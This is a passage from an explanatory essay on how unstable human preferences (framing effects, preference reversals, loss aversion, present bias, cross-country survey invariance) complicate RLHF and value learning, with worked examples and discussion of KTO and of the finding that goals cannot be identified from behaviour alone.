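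Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2023), in *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, looked for preference reversals in moral judgment. They used pairs of actions. In one, somebody kills a person directly and brutally to save 100 others, and in the other, somebody kills a person indirectly to save five. Participants compared the actions in one of three ways:

- In a choice task, they picked the action that was more morally right.
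- In a rating task, they rated how right each action was.
- In a matching task, one number of lives was missing, and they filled in the number that would make the two actions equally right.

A matching answer implies a preference. If someone writes that the direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as the indirect one, they must think the direct killing would be more right than the indirect one if it saved 100.

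In the most informative experiment, 134 students came to the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing in 53% of pairs when choosing or rating, which gave almost identical results, but in 86% when matching. Random changes of mind between sessions would go in both directions, so they could hardly produce a shift this large.

Ratings also depended on whether participants saw the two actions together. Participants who saw only one type of action rated the indirect killing as clearly more right on average than the direct killing (1.32 against 0.13). When participants saw both on one page, this preference disappeared, and the average ratings were almost the same (0.50 for the indirect killing and 0.59 for the direct).

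In *Moral preference reversals*, the published version of this research, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment. The usual explanation is that each task draws attention to something different. Without a comparison, it is hard to say whether 100 lives is a lot in such a situation, but people can judge the brutality of a killing on its own. A matching task forces them to think about the number.

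*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found similar reversals in more realistic decisions between a cancer treatment that saved more patients and one that caused less suffering. The 500 participants gave more weight to survival when matching than when choosing or rating, and more when they saw the treatments together than one after another. *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?* (Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues, 2026) also found reversals in how much punishment people thought a negligent person deserved.

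The tasks may not be as equivalent as they look. A shopper can consistently say that one coat is worth more but that they would rather own another, because value and personal taste differ. Lemli and Landy reply that this explanation applies less to ethics, where people judge which option is morally better in every task. That seems right for choosing and rating, but less so for matching, because someone who believes that no number of lives could justify a brutal killing has no natural way to express that when the task requires a number. Some of the 86% may therefore come from people who wrote down a number because they had to.

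### Effects that shrank or failed

Psychologists once thought that disgust and cleanliness, like wording, could change people's moral judgments. In a 2005 study, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at an ordinary word. Some then condemned a student representative called Dan for choosing discussion topics that appealed to both students and professors. One said, "it just seems like he's up to something". In other studies, researchers sprayed foul smells, showed disgusting film clips, or had people wash their hands before asking them to judge a moral case.

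*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* lists 29 results of this kind. It finds signs of severe publication bias, and several of the results failed to replicate. The manipulations also often didn't make people feel disgusted or clean. In a well-known 2008 experiment with only 20 people in each group, those who had unscrambled sentences about cleanliness judged wrongdoing less harshly. A 2014 replication with more than 100 people in each group found no such effect. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Landy and Goodwin also concluded that these influences are weaker than many moral psychologists claim.

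Many Labs 2 tested a related claim, that people who are easily disgusted intuitively disapprove of homosexuality. In the original study of 44 people, those who were more easily disgusted were more likely to say that a director had intentionally encouraged gay couples to kiss in public. This link was much weaker when the story didn't specify gay couples. The standardized difference between the two correlations was 0.70 in the original study and 0.05 in the replication, which had 7,117 people.

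The evidence on nudges is harder to interpret. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, such as by making one option the default, without banning anything or changing the price much. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.43. Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias that year, and the average fell to 0.04.

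A third study from 2022, by DellaVigna and Linos, needed no statistical correction because it included all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, whether or not they had been published. The nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. So a typical nudge probably works, but only slightly. The average combines very different methods, from redesigned letters to automatic enrolment, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

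One plausible reason wording effects have survived better is that people have to read the words to answer the question, whereas a smell or a flag would have to influence them despite being irrelevant to it. A reminder letter in a real trial is also only one of many influences on a person, while a participant reading about the disease has only the description to go on.

### How many people actually switch?

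A large framing effect can occur even when most people's judgments don't depend on wording. In one experiment analysed by Demaree-Cotton, a man lies to sell a faulty car. 88% of people thought lying to a friend was worse than lying to a stranger when they judged the stranger's case first, compared with 66% when they judged the friend's case first. Demaree-Cotton takes the difference of 22 percentage points as the share of people whose judgment depended on the order, which leaves 78% unaffected. The same calculation for the other significant effects in Demaree-Cotton's collection gives an average of about 80% unaffected.

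McDonald and colleagues object that comparing two groups can't show how many individuals would change their minds. The 22% is only a minimum, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 54% of people judge the lie to a friend worse in either order, 34% do so only in the first order and 12% only in the second. The totals would still be 88% and 66%, but 46% of people would have switched. For the original disease problem, the same reasoning puts the share of people who would switch between 50% and 94%.

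To measure switching directly, researchers have to show both versions to the same people. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of moral framing effect and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Such studies can overstate the effect of wording because, as the last section described, people reverse about 14% of their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas within about a week even when the question stays the same. A study of framing therefore needs a comparison group that answers one version twice, to separate switches caused by the wording from ordinary inconsistency.

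Demaree-Cotton argues more broadly that researchers mostly test unusual dilemmas on which people have weak opinions. Someone who is sure that torturing a child is wrong won't change their mind because of the wording. This fits the footbridge case, where the order of presentation made no difference. Some evidence also suggests that people's views about which features of a situation matter morally are steadier than their verdicts. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect those views.

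Philosophers dispute whether people can trust their moral intuitions without further argument. 80% may be good enough for that, but a reward model needs more. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even when people's verdicts stay the same after reframing, the strength of their intuitions may change. This matters for RLHF because the fitted score depends on the size of the majority. If 90% of annotators prefer an answer under one set of instructions and 70% under another, the majority still prefers the same answer, but the Bradley–Terry score difference falls from 2.2 to 0.85.

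Several details of presentation can also influence the same judgment. If each of five independent details had a 20% chance of deciding someone's answer, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility and points out that nobody had studied how such effects combine.

### What a second look changes

People can correct some of this inconsistency themselves. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. At first, they gave different answers to the two cases in 62% of pairs, though the average difference was only about one point. When they judged the cases again, total inconsistency fell by 23% if the cases appeared on separate screens and by 38% if each pair appeared together. Showing people their earlier answers and asking whether they were consistent didn't clearly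 help further. The gap between the two answers stayed the same in about 30% of the initially inconsistent pairs.

More consistent answers aren't necessarily closer to what people value. Barak Corren et al. (2016) found that when people considered two dilemmas together, they stopped distinguishing between intended harm and harm as a side effect. They either approved of acting in both cases or rejected it in both. Their answers alone don't show whether they realised that the distinction was unimportant or whether the side-by-side layout made them overlook something they cared about.

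This is a practical problem for RLHF because annotators usually compare two answers side by side, but users normally see only one. If people judge AI answers as they judge dilemmas, the reward model will learn what people prefer when they can compare, which may differ from what they would value in a single answer.

### What the recorded preference contains

When a framing effect is robust, the wording of a question partly creates the preference being measured. The 72% figure in the disease problem is a repeatable measurement of how people respond to the lives-saved wording, but it doesn't separate their attitude to risk from the effect of that wording.

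A simple model shows why the separation is difficult. Suppose that the score difference between the two programmes is the sum of an underlying preference and a push from the wording:

- preference + push from the lives-saved wording = 0.94
- preference + push from the deaths wording = −1.27

These two equations have three unknowns, so the choices fit three different assumptions equally well. If the two wordings have equal and opposite effects, the preference is −0.16, and people slightly favour the gamble. If the lives-saved wording is neutral, the preference is 0.94, and people clearly favour the certain programme. If the deaths wording is neutral, the preference is −1.27, and people clearly favour the gamble.

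The model also depends on the assumption that an underlying preference exists. If people work out what they want only while reading the question, the first term doesn't represent anything.

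## Can an AI learn what people want by correcting for their biases?

The disease problem left two equations with three unknowns, because nobody knew how much each wording had affected people's choices. If psychologists could measure those effects, a developer could solve for the preference. Some value-learning researchers hope to do this for human error in general. They model the mistakes people make, then look for the goals that would lead someone who makes those mistakes to behave as observed.

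Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early and influential attempt to correct for people's biases when inferring their preferences, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that assumes people want whatever they choose might predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

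### Three models of human error

The simplest model, noisy rationality, assumes that people slip at random but slip less when more is at stake:

chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × value of the option)

If α is zero, the person chooses at random, and if α is very large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and α = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which standard reward models use, so they already assume a particular pattern of human error.

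Some evidence supports the theory of noisy rationality. In the kidney experiments, people contradicted themselves most on pairs they valued almost equally. But the theory cannot represent errors that go in the same direction every time, such as those caused by framing effects.

Present bias is an error of that kind. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever is available immediately. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting to represent it:

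value now = value on arrival / (1 + k × delay)

With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, so the same person will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind on the 30th day. Someone who discounted the future by a fixed percentage per day would never switch, because delaying both payments by 30 days would shrink their values by the same proportion.

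Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky used to explain the disease problem, covers risky choices. People judge each outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, usually their current position. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value of gaining or losing an amount x as:

- value of a gain = x^0.88
- value of a loss = −2.25 × x^0.88

The exponent makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient, λ, which measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. Winning $100 adds about 58 units of value and losing $100 subtracts about 129, so a coin flip to win or lose $100 looks unattractive. The theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people give rare events too much weight.

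### What goes wrong under the wrong model

Suppose Alice would get 10 units of value from a meal at a vegetarian café and 6 from a donut. She is present-biased with k = 1, and she passes a donut shop one step before the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 6 to her and the café meal is worth 10/2 = 5. With α = 1, she buys the donut 73% of the time. If she had to commit earlier, three steps from the donut shop and four from the café, the donut would be worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café meal 10/5 = 2. She would choose the café 62% of the time.

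A learner that assumes Alice makes only random errors, and watches her at the shop door, will infer that she values a donut 1 unit more than a café meal, when she actually values it 4 units less. Another year of watching would make the learner more confident in this wrong answer.

A learner that knows about her present bias can use both kinds of choice. If D is the value of the donut and C the value of the café meal, the two choice rates imply:

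- D − C/2 = 1
- D/4 − C/5 = −0.5

The only solution is C = 10 and D = 6, which is correct.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers what simulated people want from how they move around a small map. It considers people who don't foresee their own temptation and walk straight past the donut shop, and others who take a longer route to avoid it. It can also allow for false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop is closed. In one test, a simulated person chose donuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't account for present bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

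A probability of 0.59 is only a little better than a coin toss, which is reasonable after three observations. To check whether such inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain the simulated behaviour. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. But they had already seen two episodes suggesting a preference for the café, and there was no real person whose preferences could confirm their answers. The experiment shows that the program's inferences about temptation roughly match people's, which is weaker evidence than if the program had correctly inferred what a real person wanted.

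### How well does prospect theory hold up?

The choices that led to prospect theory have replicated unusually well. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper used hypothetical questions about money, and between 64 and 141 students and university staff answered each one. In one pair of questions, most people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question divides both probabilities in the first by four, so somebody who weighted probabilities consistently would not switch.

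In 2020, an international team put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. When the team combined the data from all countries, 94% of the results replicated, and so did 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used to argue for the theory. Within individual countries, 77% of the effects were weaker than in 1979. The least reliable finding was that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. It appeared in 73% of the tests across countries.

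Prospect theory was consistent with 91% of the choices in these contrasts, compared with about 44% for expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The comparison favors prospect theory because the team counted every choice that fitted expected utility theory as fitting some version of prospect theory too. A more flexible theory also makes it harder for a value learner to infer what someone wants from their choices. To correct those choices, the learner needs the person's reference point, curve and loss aversion coefficient, which a replication of average patterns does not provide.

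The 2020 results also provide little evidence about loss aversion. Researchers can estimate λ only from choices that combine possible gains with possible losses, because in a choice between two losses, λ multiplies the value of both options equally and cancels out.

### How much more do losses matter than gains?

Loss aversion is probably the most famous and most disputed part of prospect theory. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Gal went further in an article for the public, *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, and denied that any general bias of this kind exists. Gal's examples come mostly from marketing. Gal writes that price rises do not affect shoppers more than price cuts do, and that "you will lose out by not buying" persuades no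 better than "you will gain by buying".

Simonson and Kivetz (2018) replied in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* that Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion, but thought their wider message was worthwhile.

The largest collection of estimates supports loss aversion on average. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 papers and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In an earlier version of the analysis, Brown and colleagues point out that the much-quoted 2.25 was the median for just 25 graduate students. They also describe two smaller meta-analyses, and the averages differ a good deal:

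| Evidence | λ |
|---|---|
| 25 graduate students (1992) | 2.25 |
| 607 estimates of many kinds | 1.96 |
| 109 estimates from studies of brand choice | 1.49 |
| 19 estimates, recalculated from the original data on bets | 1.31 |

A few very large values also pulled up the mean of the 607 estimates. Half the raw estimates were below about 1.7. In the analysis that gave 1.31, only six of the 19 studies found statistically significant loss aversion.

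The design of the questions explains some of the disagreement. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 2022 test in which Zeif and Yechiam reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion using its original design. But they found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 people where gains and losses covered the same range and appeared in random order. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports loss aversion coefficients between 1.25 and 1.45 for both small stakes and stakes 200 times as large. All the money in those experiments was hypothetical, though, which may matter when measuring how much losses hurt.

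A more serious problem for value learning is how much people differ. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered people a real-money coin flip that would win them $10 or lose them $12, an average loss of $1. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists asked to predict the results were almost exactly right about the students but expected only 30% of the public to accept.

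If each dollar counts equally, accepting this bet implies a λ below 10/12, or 0.83. Chapman and colleagues call such people loss tolerant. Using longer sets of questions in three representative surveys, they classified 57%, 47% and 55% of people as loss tolerant, compared with 16% to 32% of students. When no loss was possible, fewer members of the public than students preferred a coin flip for $15 to a certain $5.90, so the difference was not simply that the public liked gambling more.

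A developer who assumed that losses count double for everyone would correct about half of Americans in the wrong direction. If someone took the $10/$12 bet because losses bother them little, a system that assumes λ = 2 would have to attribute the choice to something else, perhaps a mistake or a love of gambling, and might then offer them more bets. Chapman and colleagues found that loss-tolerant people were already more likely to gamble and to have suffered a recent financial shock.

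### Present bias for money and for work

Estimates of present bias depend on what people are choosing between. Economists often measure it with a number called β, which multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate. A β of 1 means no present bias. In 2015, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked students to divide payments between dates, and to do the same with tedious work such as transcribing blurred Greek letters. They estimated β at about 0.97 for money and 0.9 for work.

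Money may be a poor test because receiving it isn't the same as enjoying it. A student who gets $20 today can spend it next month, and one who has to wait for it can spend savings in the meantime, but an hour of boredom is experienced as it happens. A 2021 meta-analysis of 220 estimates by Imai, Rutter and Camerer also found that the type of reward was the main source of variation, though the difference between reward types shrank when they corrected for selective reporting.

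Alice would not buy the donut with either figure. With a β of 0.9, the café meal would still be worth 9 to her at the shop door, against 6 for the donut. The temptation of food or cigarettes may well be stronger than the temptation to postpone typing. If so, a learner cannot use a single laboratory figure and needs a separate estimate for each kind of choice, and probably for each person.

### Prospect theory as a way to train language models

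Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used prospect theory to design a training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, rather than to estimate anyone's biases. The method trains a language model on answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable, using a formula shaped like the prospect theory value function. These labels are easier to collect than comparisons between answers, since a user can give a thumbs up to a single answer.

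The method compares the model in training with a copy from before training. For each answer, r is the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become. The reference point, z, is the average of r over the model's own answers, which in practice the developer estimates roughly from mismatched prompts and answers. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

- for a desirable answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))
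- for an undesirable answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

Here σ(u) is the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve, with u in place of the score difference, and β controls how quickly the curve flattens (it is unrelated to present bias). If an answer's probability has risen by exactly the average amount, its loss is half its weight. Raising a desirable answer's probability beyond that reduces the loss, but by less and less.

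Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this curve because the original power function made training unstable. They also replaced λ with separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers and set both to 1 by default, so the standard version of the method has no loss aversion.

KTO still matched or beat direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. To find out which parts of the formula mattered, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed them one at a time and tested the resulting models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

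| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a straight line instead of an S-curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with undesirable answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with desirable answers weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

The reference point and the S-curve both helped. Giving undesirable answers double weight, close to the average human λ of 1.96, made the model worse on two tests and made little difference on two others. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. They suggest that extra weight on undesirable answers may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

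The S-curve can limit the influence of mislabeled examples, an advantage that does not depend on psychology. Suppose a bad answer is labeled desirable by mistake, and training has already made it improbable, so that β(r − z) is −4. The slope of the KTO curve there is 0.018, so the example has almost no influence. At the same point, the curve used in direct preference optimization has a slope of 0.98, close to its maximum, so the mistake strongly influences training. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO may succeed partly because it ignores such examples, but they warn that it may also ignore difficult examples that are correct.

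They also argue that popular training methods work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a family of "human-aware losses" and show that its members, including direct preference optimization, did better than two methods outside it, though the differences were significant only in the larger models. But the definition requires little more than a reference point and a curve that never slopes downwards. It doesn't require loss aversion, or even the S-shape, so the comparison is weak evidence for prospect theory.

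One result does favour the psychological explanation of why KTO works. KTO's lead over direct preference optimization was larger when people judged the answers than when another language model did. Even so, Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary bets is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and KTO could still work even if psychologists abandoned prospect theory.

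Developers still use KTO and describe it in these terms. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual, and *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another training method, presents KTO as maximising "human utility". Good results from such training show that the formula is useful, but they are not new evidence of how people experience gains and losses.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from errors

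Value learning needs a model of human error that is true, or at least close. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't work out this model from behaviour alone, however powerful it is and however long it watches people.

They describe a person by a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Behaviour is the result of applying one to the other, p(R). Even a learner that can predict the behaviour perfectly sees only the combination. If Alice now eats a donut every day, all of these explanations predict it equally well:

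| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Donuts | She always picks what she wants most |
| Anything but donuts | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She goes to the donut shop regardless |
| The café | She gives in to temptation when she passes the shop |

In the first two rows, a perfectly rational person with reward R acts exactly like a perfectly anti-rational person with reward −R, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R. More data can't help, since both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation the learner could observe. If the learner can choose any planner, any reward fits Alice's behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, a system that tries to help her risks losing at least half as much value as it could lose in the worst case.

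Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Describing Alice as anti-rational takes only two more minus signs than describing her as rational, so the two explanations are about equally simple. An explanation in which her planner ignores all rewards is simpler still, because it needs only a list of what she does.

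They also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than these absurd ones. It has to include a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language for measuring simplicity, because any explanation could be the shortest in a sufficiently strange language.

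People nevertheless guess one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that we didn't get these beliefs from observing behaviour alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and a developer would have to build some of them into the AI. Asking Alice what she wants would be sensible, but her answer is also behaviour, and using it means assuming that she is honest and knows what she wants.

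The fairly weak assumption that people get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the most absurd explanations, such as that Alice is anti-rational. But it leaves open whether Alice loves donuts or regrets eating them, and an assistant would need to know which. People don't always agree on such questions either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work from 1984 in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which participants disagreed about which choice in a famous betting puzzle was rational.

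### How wrong can the error model be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred values go wrong as the model does. In the original example, Alice's true k was 1. If a learner assumes another number and solves the same two equations, it gets these values:

| Assumed k | Café meal | Donut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.0 |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 (correct) | 10.0 | 6.0 |
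| 2 | 10.1 | 4.4 |

Every version correctly ranks the café first, so a learner that only had to choose between the two meals would do well even with a poor estimate. But a learner that assumed k = 0.1 would estimate the value of a café meal at more than eight times its true value, and might send Alice on a long drive to get one.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases, if an adversary chose them, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how something like this can happen. If people choose A over B 99% of the time, the score difference is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. A change of less than one percentage point in behaviour therefore adds 2.3 to the difference, while the same change near an even split would add only 0.04.

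But Hong and Bhatia also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Halving the model's error then halves the largest possible error in the reward. They checked this in simulated control tasks and with human data. This is the best argument for continuing to improve psychological models, because even an imperfect one can be useful.

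Correcting for biases does not cover every kind of mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers learners that are wrong about which options a person was able to consider. A shopper who buys the product in flashy packaging may never have properly compared it with the cheaper one, but a robot that doesn't account for this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. Other mistakes about the options did much less harm, so a designer who has to guess can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

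*Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy made a learner's inferences much worse. It also found that a biased person can reveal more than a perfectly rational one if the learner has the right model of the bias. If Alice always chose whatever was best for her overall, without any noise, her choices would show only that she prefers the café. Because she changes her mind, a learner that knows k can also infer how strongly she prefers it.

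Some researchers have tried to avoid specifying biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) started with a planner close to noisy rationality and let it adapt to the behaviour of a biased simulated person. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the flexible planner was less accurate than an exact one, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of flexibility. Starting close to rationality is also a normative assumption, since it rules out people who are far from rational.

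A later result is less encouraging about present bias. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that when people discount the future hyperbolically, as Alice does, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about their reward to identify the best course of action for them. Alice was an easy case because the learner knew her k exactly, could observe her choosing both early and late, and had only two meals to compare.

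## Can value surveys be compared across countries?

AI researchers usually use international surveys to learn what the people of a whole country value, because observing individuals' choices would be slow. They compare a language model's survey answers with those of people in each country.

Comparing value surveys across countries requires measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each country. Social scientists have argued for decades about whether the surveys achieve this. Large differences between regions mostly remain when researchers check for it, but small differences between countries often can't be separated from differences in how people answer surveys.

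### How the main surveys produce their scores

AI researchers use the World Values Survey more than any other source. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), the survey's seventh wave gathered answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) counts 259 questions, on subjects from religion to economics.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used such answers to place countries on a two-dimensional map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes a common way to build this map. The method starts with each country's average answers to ten questions, such as how happy people are, how important God is to them and whether abortion can be justified. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these averages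 on which countries differ most, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. One axis of the map runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular-rational values.

Welzel later proposed an index of emancipative values, which averages answers to twelve questions in four groups:

| Component | What its three questions cover |
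|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience |
| Choice | Whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable |
| Equality | Whether men should come first in education, jobs and politics |
| Voice | Whether free speech and a greater say in government and at work should be priorities |

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, are compatible, while values on opposite sides conflict. In the short version of his questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of 21 people and rate how similar they are to each one. Researchers average the two or three ratings for each value, then usually subtract each respondent's average rating across all 21, because some people give high ratings to everything.

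The circle's main oppositions have appeared in many new samples. *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a summary of the research by the company Resonate, describes them as virtually universal in national samples from 37 countries. It also reports that societies largely agree on which values matter most. Gouveia, Milfont and colleagues, who have their own theory of values, likewise conclude that a two-dimensional structure is consistent across cultures.

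The psychologist Geert Hofstede took a different approach. He began with surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, and his model now has six dimensions, including individualism, power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and uncertainty avoidance. The current questionnaire has 24 questions. In the 2013 version, respondents rate the importance of various features of a job from 1 (utmost) to 5 (very little or none), and a country's individualism score is:

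35 × (job security − time for personal life) + 35 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work) + a constant

Each term is a country's average rating. Taking differences removes any general tendency to give high ratings, but not a problem with one question. If an awkward translation raises one average by 0.1, the score moves by 3.5 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

Hofstede's six dimensions have less support than Schwartz's circle. Beugelsdijk and Welzel re-examined them in 2018 with data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and found three dimensions, including individualism. A country's score on one of Hofstede's dimensions is also a poor guide to its scores on the others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) grouped 65 countries using all six dimensions, then regrouped them using fewer. When they used only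 one or two, the new groups matched the original ones barely better than chance. Nobody can therefore infer a country's whole profile from its individualism score, though this isn't a fault in the survey, since separate dimensions should carry separate information.

### How identical values can give different averages

Suppose people in two countries hold the same opinions about two statements and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). In country A, three-quarters of the people on each side choose the "strongly" option. In country B, where people express themselves more moderately, only a quarter do.

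| | People who agree, in both countries | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 80% | 3.25 | 2.95 |
| Second statement | 20% | 1.75 | 2.05 |

People in A seem to favor the first statement more and the second less, although the same share agrees in both countries. Subtracting each country's overall average wouldn't correct this, because that average is 2.5 in both. A larger sample wouldn't help either. With 1,500 people per country, the random error in the difference between the averages is only about 0.03, so the false gap of 0.30 would look very reliable.

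Both countries still rank the first statement above the second, so comparing how each country ranks its values is safer than comparing one value's average across countries. However, a bad translation of one statement could change the ranking too.

*The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) lists other sources of error that affect a whole country at once, including translation, sampling, response rates and how the survey is carried out. *WV6 Results By Country* (2019) describes a sample from the sixth wave of the World Values Survey in which researchers randomly chose city blocks, then 20 households in each block, and interviewed the person in each household with the most recent birthday. They then weighted the answers to match the national population. Weighting can correct for having too few young men, for instance, but not for differences in values between young men who answer the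 door and those who don't.

Using an interviewer can strongly affect survey answers. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) examined questions about trust in the European Social Survey, which normally uses interviewers. In the tenth round, during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round, when interviewers returned. Countries that kept interviewers saw no such drop. People probably give more agreeable answers to an interviewer.

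### The dispute over invariance

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested whether the questions behind each axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map measure the same thing. They found little evidence that the public holds a consistent set of attitudes matching either axis. Welzel's newer indices did somewhat better, but the scores did not seem comparable outside a few advanced post-industrial democracies.

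Sokolov points out that their test of emancipative values covered only two of the four components and four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them each represented by a single country. Sokolov ran a fuller test, covering all ten zones, and reached the same conclusion. In every zone, at least one of the twelve questions had a weak, absent or negative relationship with its component. The index therefore failed even configural invariance, the least strict level. Under a method that tolerates small differences, only the "choice" component was comparable across countries.

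Welzel and Inglehart replied in 2016 that such criticism applies the wrong standard. In their view, the index of emancipative values adds up different achievements and does not measure a hidden trait that causes people's answers. A survey of drinking similarly adds up beer, wine and spirits without requiring wine drinkers to like beer. They also argued that individual errors cancel out in a national average, and that an index is good if it predicts what it should. Theirs explained 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries in areas such as economic development and the performance of institutions.

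Sokolov accepts that individual errors cancel out but points out that errors shared by a whole country do not. They can even create correlations. Suppose that countries' true averages on two questions are unrelated, but a national habit of answering shifts both averages by the same amount. If these shifts vary between countries as much as the true averages do, the observed averages will correlate at 0.50. The bias was smaller in a real case, where the correlation between "choice" and willingness to fight for one's country was −0.50 with simple averages and −0.44 after Sokolov corrected "choice" for measurement error.

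This argument is less damaging to correlations with national income or other things measured without surveys. But Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, object that the way people answer surveys may also depend on wealth or schooling, so an index can predict such things and still be biased. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, add that checking an index against other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable.

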